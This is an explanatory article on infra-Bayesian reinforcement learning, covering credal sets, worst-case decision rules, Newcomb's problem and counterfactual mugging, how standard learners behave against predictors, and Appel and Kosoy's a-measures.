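# Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning and its likeness to functional decision theory

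## Background: learning agents, sets of probabilities and decision theories

Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a mathematical theory of agents that learn by acting in a world they cannot fully describe. Reinforcement learning studies agents that act, observe the results and try to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most of its theory assumes that the agent's list of possible worlds includes the real one. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) dropped that assumption in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Each hypothesis of an ordinary Bayesian agent gives an exact probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas each hypothesis of an infra-Bayesian agent is a set of probability distributions. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the course of action with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set.

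An agent cannot fully describe a world that contains a good predictor of that agent. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1960s. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed one of the more recent answers, functional decision theory, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In many problems with predictors, infra-Bayesian agents make the choices that functional decision theory recommends. Their choices follow from a rule about uncertainty, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares start from a view of what a decision is.

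### A two-armed bandit

The simplest learning problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) explains the standard vocabulary with a bird and three levers, but two are enough to explain it.

Suppose a machine has two arms. The left arm pays one coin on half of all pulls, and the agent knows this. The right arm pays one coin with a fixed probability, either 0.8 or 0.3, and the agent does not know which. At each step the agent takes an action (pulling an arm) and receives an observation (a coin or nothing). A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, for instance "right, coin; right, nothing". An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible observation. The two candidate environments here are Good, in which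 the right arm pays with probability 0.8, and Poor, in which it pays with probability 0.3. Neither depends on earlier pulls, but the definition allows environments that do, such as Gelb's example of a lever that always pays a bird unless the bird used it last, in which case it pays half the time.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history. Examples are "always pull left" and "pull right ten times, then keep pulling right only if it has paid at least six coins". A policy covers even histories that may never occur, which matters when predictors are involved.

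Reward is a number that scores what happens, here 1 for a coin and 0 for nothing. Since the future has no fixed end, the agent discounts: a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The total reward is

U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

and the factor 1 − γ keeps it between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the first pull carries a tenth of the total weight and the second pull 9 per cent. As γ approaches 1 the agent becomes patient, and distant pulls count almost as much as the next one.

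Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of a stated benchmark. In the classical theory, the benchmark is the most reward an agent could expect if it knew the environment from the start. This is 0.8 in Good (always pull right) and 0.5 in Poor (always pull left). "Always pull left" therefore has a regret of 0.3 in Good and none in Poor, while "always pull right" has none in Good and 0.2 in Poor. No policy has zero regret in both, because the agent can learn about the right arm only by pulling it. But a patient agent loses only a tiny share of its total reward this way. Gelb calls a class of environments learnable if one can choose a policy for each γ so that regret shrinks to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1.

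Some classes fail this test. For example, an agent may face two doors, one leading to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, in a class of two environments that differ only in which door is which. The agent's first choice determines all its later rewards, so no policy does well in both environments. Learning theorists call such irreversible mistakes traps.

### Priors and realizability

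A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible. If the agent gives Good and Poor one half each, it expects the right arm to pay with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 on the first pull. If that pull pays, Bayes' rule raises the probability of Good to 8/11, and the chance that the next pull pays rises to about 0.66. If it pays nothing, the probability of Good falls to 2/9 and the chance of a coin on the next pull to about 0.41, below the left arm's 0.5. An agent that cared only about its next coin would then switch to the left arm, where it would learn nothing more, and so never return to the right. A patient agent tries the right arm a few more times, because if the environment is Good, the extra coins from many later pulls would outweigh those lost while testing. The Bayes-optimal policy balances immediate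 reward against learning so as to maximise expected total reward under the prior.

Gelb proves that Bayes-optimal policies learn any countable class of environments that is learnable at all, provided that the prior gives every environment in the class positive probability. This guarantee covers only environments in the class, so it relies on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. When realizability holds and the prior gives the true environment any positive probability, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins applies. As Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the agent's predictions then converge to the truth along the policy it follows, although it may keep false beliefs about what would have happened under another policy.

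Now suppose the machine's owner changes the right arm's odds from pull to pull, by a scheme of his own. Neither Good nor Poor describes this machine, so the theorem no longer applies, and the agent's predictions may never settle near the truth.

A longer list of hypotheses would help with this owner, but Appel and Kosoy doubt that any list is long enough for the real world. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, while the real world contains the agent and things more complex still. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave a second reason, self-reference. If someone told you a prediction of what you will do, you might do the opposite, so an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. She sees predictors as a special case of this problem. If something in the environment can predict the agent, the agent cannot predict it in turn, so no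 hypothesis the agent can use describes that environment exactly.

A reader of Gelb's post questioned whether something too complex to simulate is therefore impossible to learn. For example, an unknown function on networks might return either the size of the largest group of nodes that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner who can choose the inputs can tell the two hypotheses apart with one query, by asking about a network in which every node is linked to every other. A respondent agreed but called such cases contrived, arguing that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a class of hypotheses that is practical to write down and feasible to learn also contained an exact description of the universe. That seems right for agents in the open world, though it is a judgement of plausibility,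 not a theorem.

### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

An agent may know something about the world without being able to describe it completely. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern that the agent could compute. A single probability distribution has to assign definite probabilities to the remaining bits, and so does an average of many distributions, since it is itself a single distribution. A set of distributions can leave those probabilities unspecified. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to zeros in those places, whatever probabilities they assign to the other bits.

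The use of sets of probabilities to represent belief is older than infra-Bayesianism. In the 1970s the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a rational person's state of belief may be a convex set of probability functions, and in 1991 the statistician Peter Walley published a systematic theory under the name imprecise probability. Kosoy told AXRP that she had taken the idea from that field, though she had read little of it at the time, and that the main novelty of her work with Appel was connecting it to reinforcement learning. Others have applied the idea in neighbouring areas; *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), for instance, uses sets of probabilities to model data whose source changes between training and use.

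A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents one imprecise belief. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so some member gives the lowest expected reward. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. For example, if the chance of rain may be 0.2 or 0.4, it may also be 0.3. Including mixtures doesn't change the worst-case expected reward, because the expected reward under a mixture is an average of the expected rewards under the distributions being mixed and cannot be lower than the lowest of them. A credal set expresses Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which the agent has no grounds to assign a single probability.

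The lower expectation of a reward is the smallest expected reward over all members of the set. Suppose the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn of red and black balls is between 0.3 and 0.45. A ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red has a lower expectation of 0.3, and a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black has a lower expectation of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Together the tickets always pay 1, but their separate lower expectations add up to 0.85. Lower expectations, unlike ordinary ones, need not add up, because a different member of the set is the worst case for each ticket. The difference of 0.15 is the width of the interval, which measures how uncertain the agent is about the probability of red.

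Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. If a hypothesis *H* is a set of environments, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

min over *e* in *H* of E[U | π, *e*]

where E[U | π, *e*] is the expected total reward of the policy in the environment *e*. Some of the literature, including Gelb's posts, works with losses in place of rewards; the agent then picks the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss, which comes to the same thing.

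If the owner keeps changing the odds, the agent might know only that the right arm's probability stays between 0.3 and 0.8 at every pull. The lower expectation of a pull on the right is then 0.3, so a maximin agent pulls left for a certain 0.5. The Bayesian with even odds on Good and Poor started on the right because its expectation there was 0.55. The maximin agent also has no reason to experiment, since it can't learn from earlier pulls what the owner will do next.

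The agent can learn again when it has several such hypotheses. Suppose that under one hypothesis the right arm's probability always stays between 0.6 and 0.8, and under another it always stays between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent can then find out which range is correct, even though it will never learn the owner's scheme. It puts a prior over the two sets and maximises the prior-weighted average of their lower expectations. Regret is now measured against the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, which is 0.6 if the higher range is correct and 0.5 if the lower one is. The agent needs one of its sets to contain the world, but it no longer needs a hypothesis that describes the world exactly.

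Appel and Kosoy call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst environment "Murphy", but nobody has to believe that Murphy exists. The lower expectation is a minimum, and an agent will do better on average if its environment is not hostile. Imprecise probability does not require this decision rule, and whether such caution is reasonable is disputed. Credal sets also cause a problem if the agent updates each member separately by Bayes' rule, because it can then abandon a plan that it rightly judged best beforehand. Appel and Kosoy had to add information to the sets to prevent this.

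### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to the literature in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already made her forecast and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

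According to causal decision theory, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended in 1978, the agent should take the action that causes the best outcome. The agent's action cannot change what is already in the boxes. If the opaque box is full with probability *q*, taking only that box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so the causal theorist takes both.

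Under evidential decision theory, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work in the 1960s, an agent takes the action it would be most glad to learn it had taken. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, someone who takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and someone who takes both boxes can expect $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box.

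A functional decision theorist treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to the same sum. So when the agent imagines taking both boxes, she must also imagine that the predictor foresaw it, and she therefore takes only one.

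In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent uses its prior to choose a complete policy, as though it had not yet observed anything, and then follows that policy. It uses its observations to determine which part of the policy applies, but not to reconsider whether the policy was a good one. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy is to take one box.

Functional and evidential decision theory agree about the boxes but disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential theorist abstains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal and functional theorists both smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two cases differently because the predictor models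 the agent, so its forecast depends on how the agent decides, whereas the lesion computes nothing about that decision.

James Joyce and other causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that poor results in a rigged game don't count against a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the game would be rigged if the predictor paid agents for *how* they reason, but she pays for a predicted choice, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box, however it reasons. This answer shows that the problem is different from a prize for following an arbitrary rule. It will not persuade someone who thinks that, once the boxes are filled, the only thing left to decide is whether to take the extra $1,000.

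On AXRP, Kosoy described updateless and functional decision theory as two names for one theory, and said that nobody had defined it with full mathematical precision before infra-Bayesianism. Yudkowsky and Soares's paper does have a section of formal definitions, but it remains unsettled how to reason about a function giving an output that it mathematically does not give. Updateless and functional decision theory also differ in what the agent chooses, at least if functional decision theory is stated in terms of single actions.

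### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

In an environment as defined above, the probability of the next observation depends only on the history and the latest action, so a Bayesian agent that plans its whole policy in advance does as well as one that works out its best action after each history. If a predictor is present, one agent can do better than the other.

In counterfactual mugging, a problem Kosoy described on AXRP, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. A policy of paying earns $499,950 on average, while refusing earns nothing. But an agent that has already seen heads and compares its actions finds that paying costs $100 and brings in nothing, so it refuses, even though it would have committed to paying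 before the toss if it could. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem whose outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as its actions. In Newcomb's problem itself, the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses, so its policy amounts to a single action and the difference between policy and action is easy to miss. The difference is clear in counterfactual mugging, where the payment after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads.

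Appel and Kosoy noticed that the maximin rule allows this kind of dependence. The worst environment is whichever one is worst for the agent's chosen policy, so changing the policy can change which environment the agent is evaluated against. This can happen even when every environment in the set is an ordinary one with no access to the agent's policy. A faithful model of a predictor requires additional formalism, but the likeness to functional decision theory begins with this dependence.

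### How the programme developed

Kosoy first set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which would let researchers prove, under stated assumptions, that a particular AI design pursues the goals its makers intended. Her restatement, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with a prior over all computable environments. It lists AIXI's flaws as a model, including the failure of realizability, traps and limits on computation. Kosoy complains there that people often mistake infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda.

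Infra-Bayesianism began when Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set out to collect Kosoy's scattered posts about "incomplete models", an earlier attempt to reason with sets of environments. The details did not work out, Kosoy found a more general construction that covered the earlier ideas, and after five months they published the first posts of their sequence in August 2020. By their own account, almost all of the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's, while Appel wrote the text and worked out the proofs from sketches. They named decision theory as a goal from the start, and one of their three opening requirements was that the framework could express problems in which the environment responds to what the agent would do. The agreement with functional decision theory is therefore partly by design. Later work turned to how quickly such agents learn, including a master's thesis in which Kosoy analysed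 regret for an infra-Bayesian version of a standard bandit problem.

The 2020 sequence is difficult, and Appel and Kosoy have since added a note advising newcomers to start instead with *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part sequence that Gelb began in May 2025. They explain that the notation of the 2020 sequence is obsolete and that they did not write it with teaching in mind. Gelb's sequence starts with the motivation, then covers classical reinforcement learning and credal sets, and ends with repeated versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. Gelb uses "credal set" for what Appel and Kosoy called a crisp infradistribution, and "causal law" for their "belief function", a map from each policy to the set of distributions it might lead to.

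## How ordinary learning agents fail when misinformed or predicted

When all of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are false, more data can make it more confident without making it more accurate. Learners without explicit hypotheses have a different problem if something in the environment can predict their behavior, because the rewards they are trying to estimate change as they learn.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

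Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6, and gives each possibility one half. In fact the coin is fair. A head is 1.5 times as likely under the 0.6 hypothesis as under the other, so by Bayes' rule each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After any number of flips,

log-odds of 0.6 against 0.4 = (heads − tails) × ln 1.5

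where ln 1.5 is about 0.405. The difference between heads and tails averages zero, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips its standard deviation is 100, so the log-odds are typically about 40 in size, which means odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one. There is only about a 9 per cent chance that the agent is still less than 99 per cent sure of one of its two false hypotheses.

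Chance determines which hypothesis the agent believes. The numbers of heads and tails will become equal again infinitely often, so the agent switches between the hypotheses forever, with longer and longer periods of near-certainty in between.

A bookmaker could profit from this by selling tickets for 0.55 coins each, some paying one coin on heads and others one coin on tails. Every ticket is worth 0.5 coins, but the agent values its favourite at nearly 0.6. It buys one whenever the counts of heads and tails differ by at least three. Over 10,000 flips, it buys about 9,600 tickets on average and loses about 480 coins.

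If the coin's true probability of heads were 0.55, the agent would settle on 0.6, the nearer of its hypotheses, and its predictions would be off by only 0.05. So a false prior can still give tolerable predictions. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives two examples that show how much this depends on the world. Her agent treats every possible bias as equally likely but assumes that the flips are independent. After *s* heads in *n* flips, it gives the next head a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, this probability converges to one half, so the agent gets the overall frequency right even though it misses the pattern.

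Now suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads and gives the next one a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are all tails. It then gives tails a probability of 11/17, and the next sixteen flips are all heads. At the end of every run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, and then the coin switches to the other side. Each run of mistakes is about twice as long as the one before.

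Some guarantees for Bayesians hold without realizability. According to adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), the best one that Appel and Kosoy found for passive prediction is a theorem of Cosma Shalizi's that requires the world to be ergodic. Roughly, this means that the world eventually settles into a fixed statistical pattern, which the doubling runs never do. Kosoy doubts that the real world does so on any useful timescale, and she told Filan (2021) in an AXRP interview that everything interesting happens before physical systems reach equilibrium. Ergodicity doesn't help the agent with two coins either. A fair coin is ergodic, but both of the agent's hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so the data cannot settle the choice between them.

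### The grain of truth problem

A designer who suspects that a prior is too narrow can add hypotheses to it, but this is difficult if the world contains other agents as capable as the learner. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis positive probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a class of strategies for which learning agents can have such priors about each other.

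*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who play a known game. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class, and each wants a strategy with low regret against everything in that class. Such a strategy may not belong to the class itself. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, for instance, the class might contain only "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". A good learner watches the opponent's first move and from then on plays whatever beats it, and this strategy is not in the class. If Alice and Bob both learn in this way, each plays a strategy that the other's hypotheses exclude. They could add the new strategy to the class, but then they would need a strategy that also does well against the addition, and that strategy may again be outside the class.

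One of two agents can be right about the other. Kosoy told Filan that a stronger agent can include a weaker one among its hypotheses, but that two agents usually cannot each include the other.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) offers a way around this by constructing a class that contains every computable policy and also the Bayes-optimal policies for a very broad range of priors over the class itself. The construction uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracles. Even then, Bayes-optimal agents in an unknown environment may never come to act optimally. Agents that use Thompson sampling, however, draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a while as if it were true. They converge to approximate Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain much by changing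 strategy alone.

Kosoy objects that reflective oracles are fragile because the agents must agree in advance on which oracle and what kind of prior to use, and independently built agents would have little reason to do so. She and Pathak still list the problem as open, since they want a general and natural class that contains its own learner.

Learning theorists usually respond to a false hypothesis class with agnostic guarantees. These require no assumptions about the environment, but ensure only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in a given set. Kosoy and Pathak argue that this rarely works for agents that act. In bandit problems, regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies in the set, so the guarantee is useless in practice even for a large finite set, and impossibility results are easy to prove for infinite sets. In general reinforcement learning,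 agnostic learning usually requires an infeasible amount of data.

### Betting against a predictor

Gelb's thought experiment "Dutch-booking Bayesians" illustrates the problem of predictors. A Dutch book is a series of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. The experiment has two yes-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability one half. A predictor, again called Omega, chooses which question to ask. The other player may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

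Bob is a Bayesian who thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely. He also makes the ordinary causal assumption that what he says has no effect on what is true. If he thinks Omega's choice of question is no evidence about the answer, he expects to gain 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 on average from a bet, so he bets.

But Omega knows the true answers and can foresee what Bob would say to each question. The probability that Bob would get both right is 1/4. Otherwise, Omega asks him one he will get wrong. His average payoff is therefore 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475 a round. Over a hundred rounds he expects to gain $5 but instead loses about $47.50. Bob can still win a single round, so his loss becomes practically certain only over many rounds.

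Revising his opinion of Omega would not stop Bob from betting. Suppose he believes that, when Omega asks the first question, the answer is yes with probability *q*. Whatever *q* is, either yes or no has a probability of at least one half, so he expects one of the two bets to be worth at least $0.05. No single probability distribution can make him refuse unless he drops the causal assumption and believes that answering yes makes the true answer no.

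Gelb's infra-Bayesian player, Ingrid, holds the set of all distributions Bob might have chosen. For any answers she plans to give, the set includes a distribution under which Omega picks the question she would get wrong. Betting therefore has a negative lower expectation, while refusing is worth zero, so she refuses.

This comparison assumes that Bob and Ingrid don't randomize their answers. If Bob chose his answer by tossing a coin that Omega could not foresee, he would be right half the time whichever question came up, and he would gain $0.05 a round. But a Bayesian has no reason to do this, since he never expects the coin to do better than his preferred answer. Ingrid would have a reason to toss the coin, because doing so is worth $0.05 under every distribution in her set. If Omega could foresee the coin too, both would lose by tossing it. The result therefore depends on whether the predictor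 knows what the player will do or only the probability of each choice.

### Learners whose rewards depend on their policy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms do not use explicit hypotheses about the world. They estimate how much reward each action brings and favour the actions with the highest estimates. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) examines how such learners behave when the environment responds to their policy.

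The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. The careful days may well have better results, because the reduction in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front. Journeys get even longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of careful driving under a mixed policy, and that effect changed when the policy did.

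In the model that Bell and colleagues use, the reward and the next state depend on the current state, the action and the probabilities with which the policy picks each action. Their agents keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. In a problem with only one state and no concern for the future, a common rule is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

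where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it explores by trying another. A softmax agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β). At a high "temperature" β it chooses almost evenly, and as β falls it concentrates on the action with the highest estimate.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. The predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent takes only the opaque box, but not what it will do on the day, and fills the box with probability *p*. The average rewards are

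one box: 10*p*

two boxes: 5 + 10*p*

the policy as a whole: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*

The best policy is to always take one box, which gives a reward of 10. But at every value of *p*, taking two boxes gives 5 more than taking one, and a learner that compares actions will notice this difference.

Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner's policy can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem requires the agent's estimates to become accurate whenever its policy converges, and its choices to become greedy in the limit. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning meet the first condition if rewards change continuously with the policy, the agent never stops exploring, and its learning rates are suitable.

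In outline, the proof is by contradiction. If the policy converged to one that keeps taking some action even though another has a higher expected reward under that policy, the agent's estimates would eventually show the difference. A greedy agent would then take the worse action less and less often, which contradicts the assumed convergence. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take two boxes, which yields a reward of 5. An agent that stops exploring might by luck keep taking only one box, because it never discovers that the second box would add 5.

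A ratifiable policy can be far worse than the best policy. In another of their examples, the first action always gives a reward 1 higher than the second, but both rewards fall steeply as the policy moves away from an even mix. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and gets a reward of about 0.5. A learner that sees the first action do better every time can only converge to always taking it, which gives a reward of −24. Here even an agent that has stopped exploring cannot settle on the best policy, because it would still take both actions and keep seeing the difference in reward.

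Some problems have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent must coordinate with a partner who draws actions from the agent's own policy. They earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. "Always A" and "always B" are both ratifiable, as is choosing A a third of the time, which earns each of them only 2/3 on average. A learner could settle on the best policy, "always A", or on either of the other two.

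The theorem is about what these algorithms do, so it does not settle the old dispute among philosophers over whether rational choice requires ratifiability.

### Death in Damascus and policies that never settle

Ratifiability and optimality agree in Death in Damascus, a problem that Gibbard and Harper discussed in their defence of causal decision theory. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts you will be, and if you meet him, you die. Any definite plan is self-defeating, because once you settle on one city, you would rather be in the other.

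Bell and colleagues make survival worth 10 and let Death know only the probability *p* that you stay. Staying is worth 10(1 − *p*) and fleeing 10*p*, so the policy earns 20*p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is zero if you always stay or always flee, and highest, at 5, when *p* = 0.5. Staying and fleeing are worth the same only at *p* = 0.5, so the best policy is also the only ratifiable one.

A learner may still be unable to reach an even mix. An ε-greedy agent always gives most of its probability to one city, so its policy cannot converge. Softmax agents can mix, and in the experiments they often did. To make the correct mix easy to tell from the even choices a softmax agent makes at high temperature, the experiments used an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The correct mix is then to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, for an average reward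 of about 6.7.

Softmax agents reliably found the right mix when the temperature fell slowly enough. The temperature on round *n* was *n*^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. The experiment included 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for each of a range of α values, and 510,000 trials at each setting near α = 0.5, where the curve of success rates has a kink. A trial counted as a success if the agent ended by valuing Aleppo at 5.5 or more, since an agent that always fled there would value it at about 5.

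Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a "Repellor Problem" with three actions, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. Near that policy, however, the rewards push a softmax agent away from it. They proved that the agent's policy almost surely never converges, under mild conditions on how the agent explores and learns.

Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors may be a more natural case. The opponent picks each move with the same probabilities as the agent, and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock is optimal because every round is a draw. But paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock, so the policy is not ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is the even mix, which averages −3 and is the worst policy available. In five runs each, softmax and ε-greedy agents failed to settle, and the ε-greedy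 agents switched from one favoured move to the next in cycles of growing length. The conjecture that neither can converge here is unproven.

An agent whose policy never settles can still earn a good average reward. Bell and colleagues showed that if a nearly greedy learner's action frequencies converge, all actions with a positive limiting frequency must yield equal reward when the agent plays each one constantly. In Newcomb's problem, constant one-boxing yields 10 and constant two-boxing yields 5, so if the frequencies converge, the agent must end up choosing one action almost all the time, and that action need not be two-boxing.

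For example, an ε-greedy agent that averages all its past rewards for each action and happens to start with one box will value one box at about 10. When it explores by taking two boxes, it finds the opaque box full and collects 15, so it switches. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty, and after a few rewards of 5 the agent's estimate for two boxes falls below 10 again and it returns to one box. These episodes become rarer as exploration does, and the average reward approaches 10. An agent that starts with two boxes typically stays with them, because it finds nothing when it explores by taking one box. The convergence theorem rules out a policy that settles on one box, but it still allows an agent to take one box nearly always.

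An alternative is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Earlier work found that such learners converge to the best policy among those they consider. This avoids the failure in principle, but Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the approach is practical.

### What the predictor can foresee

Kosoy has claimed that ordinary learners do well in a repeated Newcomb's problem, which seems to contradict this theorem. In a comment on Finnveden's (2019) post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, she wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing because one-boxing gives it the money. The agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear, which is physically false but fits everything it observes.

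Kosoy assumes a different predictor from Bell and colleagues. Her Omega foresees the action itself, so one box always pays 10, two boxes always pay 5, and any competent bandit algorithm will learn to take one. Bell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the problem is an ordinary one for reinforcement learning if the predictor forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Their own predictor knows only the probability of each action. The difference matters when an agent that normally takes one box tries two as an experiment. Kosoy's predictor has foreseen the experiment and left the opaque box empty, so the agent learns that two boxes pay badly. The other predictor expected the agent to take one box as usual and filled the opaque box, so the agent gets 15.

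Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities of its actions. But someone who also knew the seed of the program's random-number generator could predict the action itself.

In Finnveden's comment thread, Kosoy distinguished two weaker predictors. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, she expects one-boxing. For example, if it predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice, taking both boxes gains 5 now but loses 10 in the next round, so an agent with a discount factor γ above 0.5 does better to keep taking one. If the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, she expects the agent to converge to two-boxing. This is close to the case that Bell and colleagues later studied, and the two sides agree on it.

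Abram Demski, who works on the same questions, argued to Kosoy that impatience does not seem to justify taking both boxes. If an agent that cares little about the future meets a predictor that can judge it well even before the first round, it would earn more on that round by being a predictable one-boxer. Kosoy replied that an agent that prefers immediate gain should take both, and that her claims about convergence concern agents whose patience increases without limit. The two were partly arguing about different games, because Demski's predictor can forecast the first choice from the agent's code, while Kosoy's reply fits a predictor that has to learn from earlier rounds.

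An ordinary learner can fail even against a predictor that foresees every action, if the predictor rewards what the agent would have done in another situation. In repeated counterfactual mugging, the agent receives the million after tails, when it has no choice to make, so the reward doesn't raise its estimate of paying above its estimate of refusing. The agent learns to refuse and stops receiving the million. Kosoy wrote in 2019 that it was unclear how any agent could learn from observation that its reward depends on what it would do in another situation, and she thought that even learners with incomplete models would need a way to commit in advance. By her 2021 interview with Filan, she counted counterfactual mugging among the problems that infra-Bayesianism solves.

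## How an infra-Bayesian agent holds and updates beliefs

An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging must still care, after the coin lands heads, about what would have happened after tails. But once an agent updates on heads by Bayes' rule, the tails branch has probability zero and no longer affects the agent's expectations. Appel and Kosoy therefore attached an extra number to each probability distribution in an infra-Bayesian belief, to record the reward from branches that the agent's observations have ruled out.

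### Measures with a scale and an offset

The simplest infra-Bayesian belief is a credal set. To make updating work, Appel and Kosoy replaced each distribution in the set with an a-measure (short for "affine measure"), a pair

(λμ, b)

where μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset, neither of them negative. If *f* gives the total reward of each history, on a scale from 0 to 1, the value of the a-measure is

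λE_μ[*f*] + b

An ordinary distribution is the a-measure with λ = 1 and b = 0.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent receives a reward of 0.8 immediately or gets one pull of an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Before the toss, the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the agent gets the pull, half of the original probability remains, so λ = 0.5. The other outcome would have contributed 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the expected reward, so b = 0.4. The agent therefore values the pull at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.65, the same as before the toss. A Bayesian would value it at 0.5, without counting the 0.8 the agent would have received if the coin had landed the other way.

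### Infradistributions

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets certain conditions. Its lower expectation is the value of its worst member:

E(*f*) = min over (λμ, b) in the set of λE_μ[*f*] + b

As nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* puts it, infradistributions generalise credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions.

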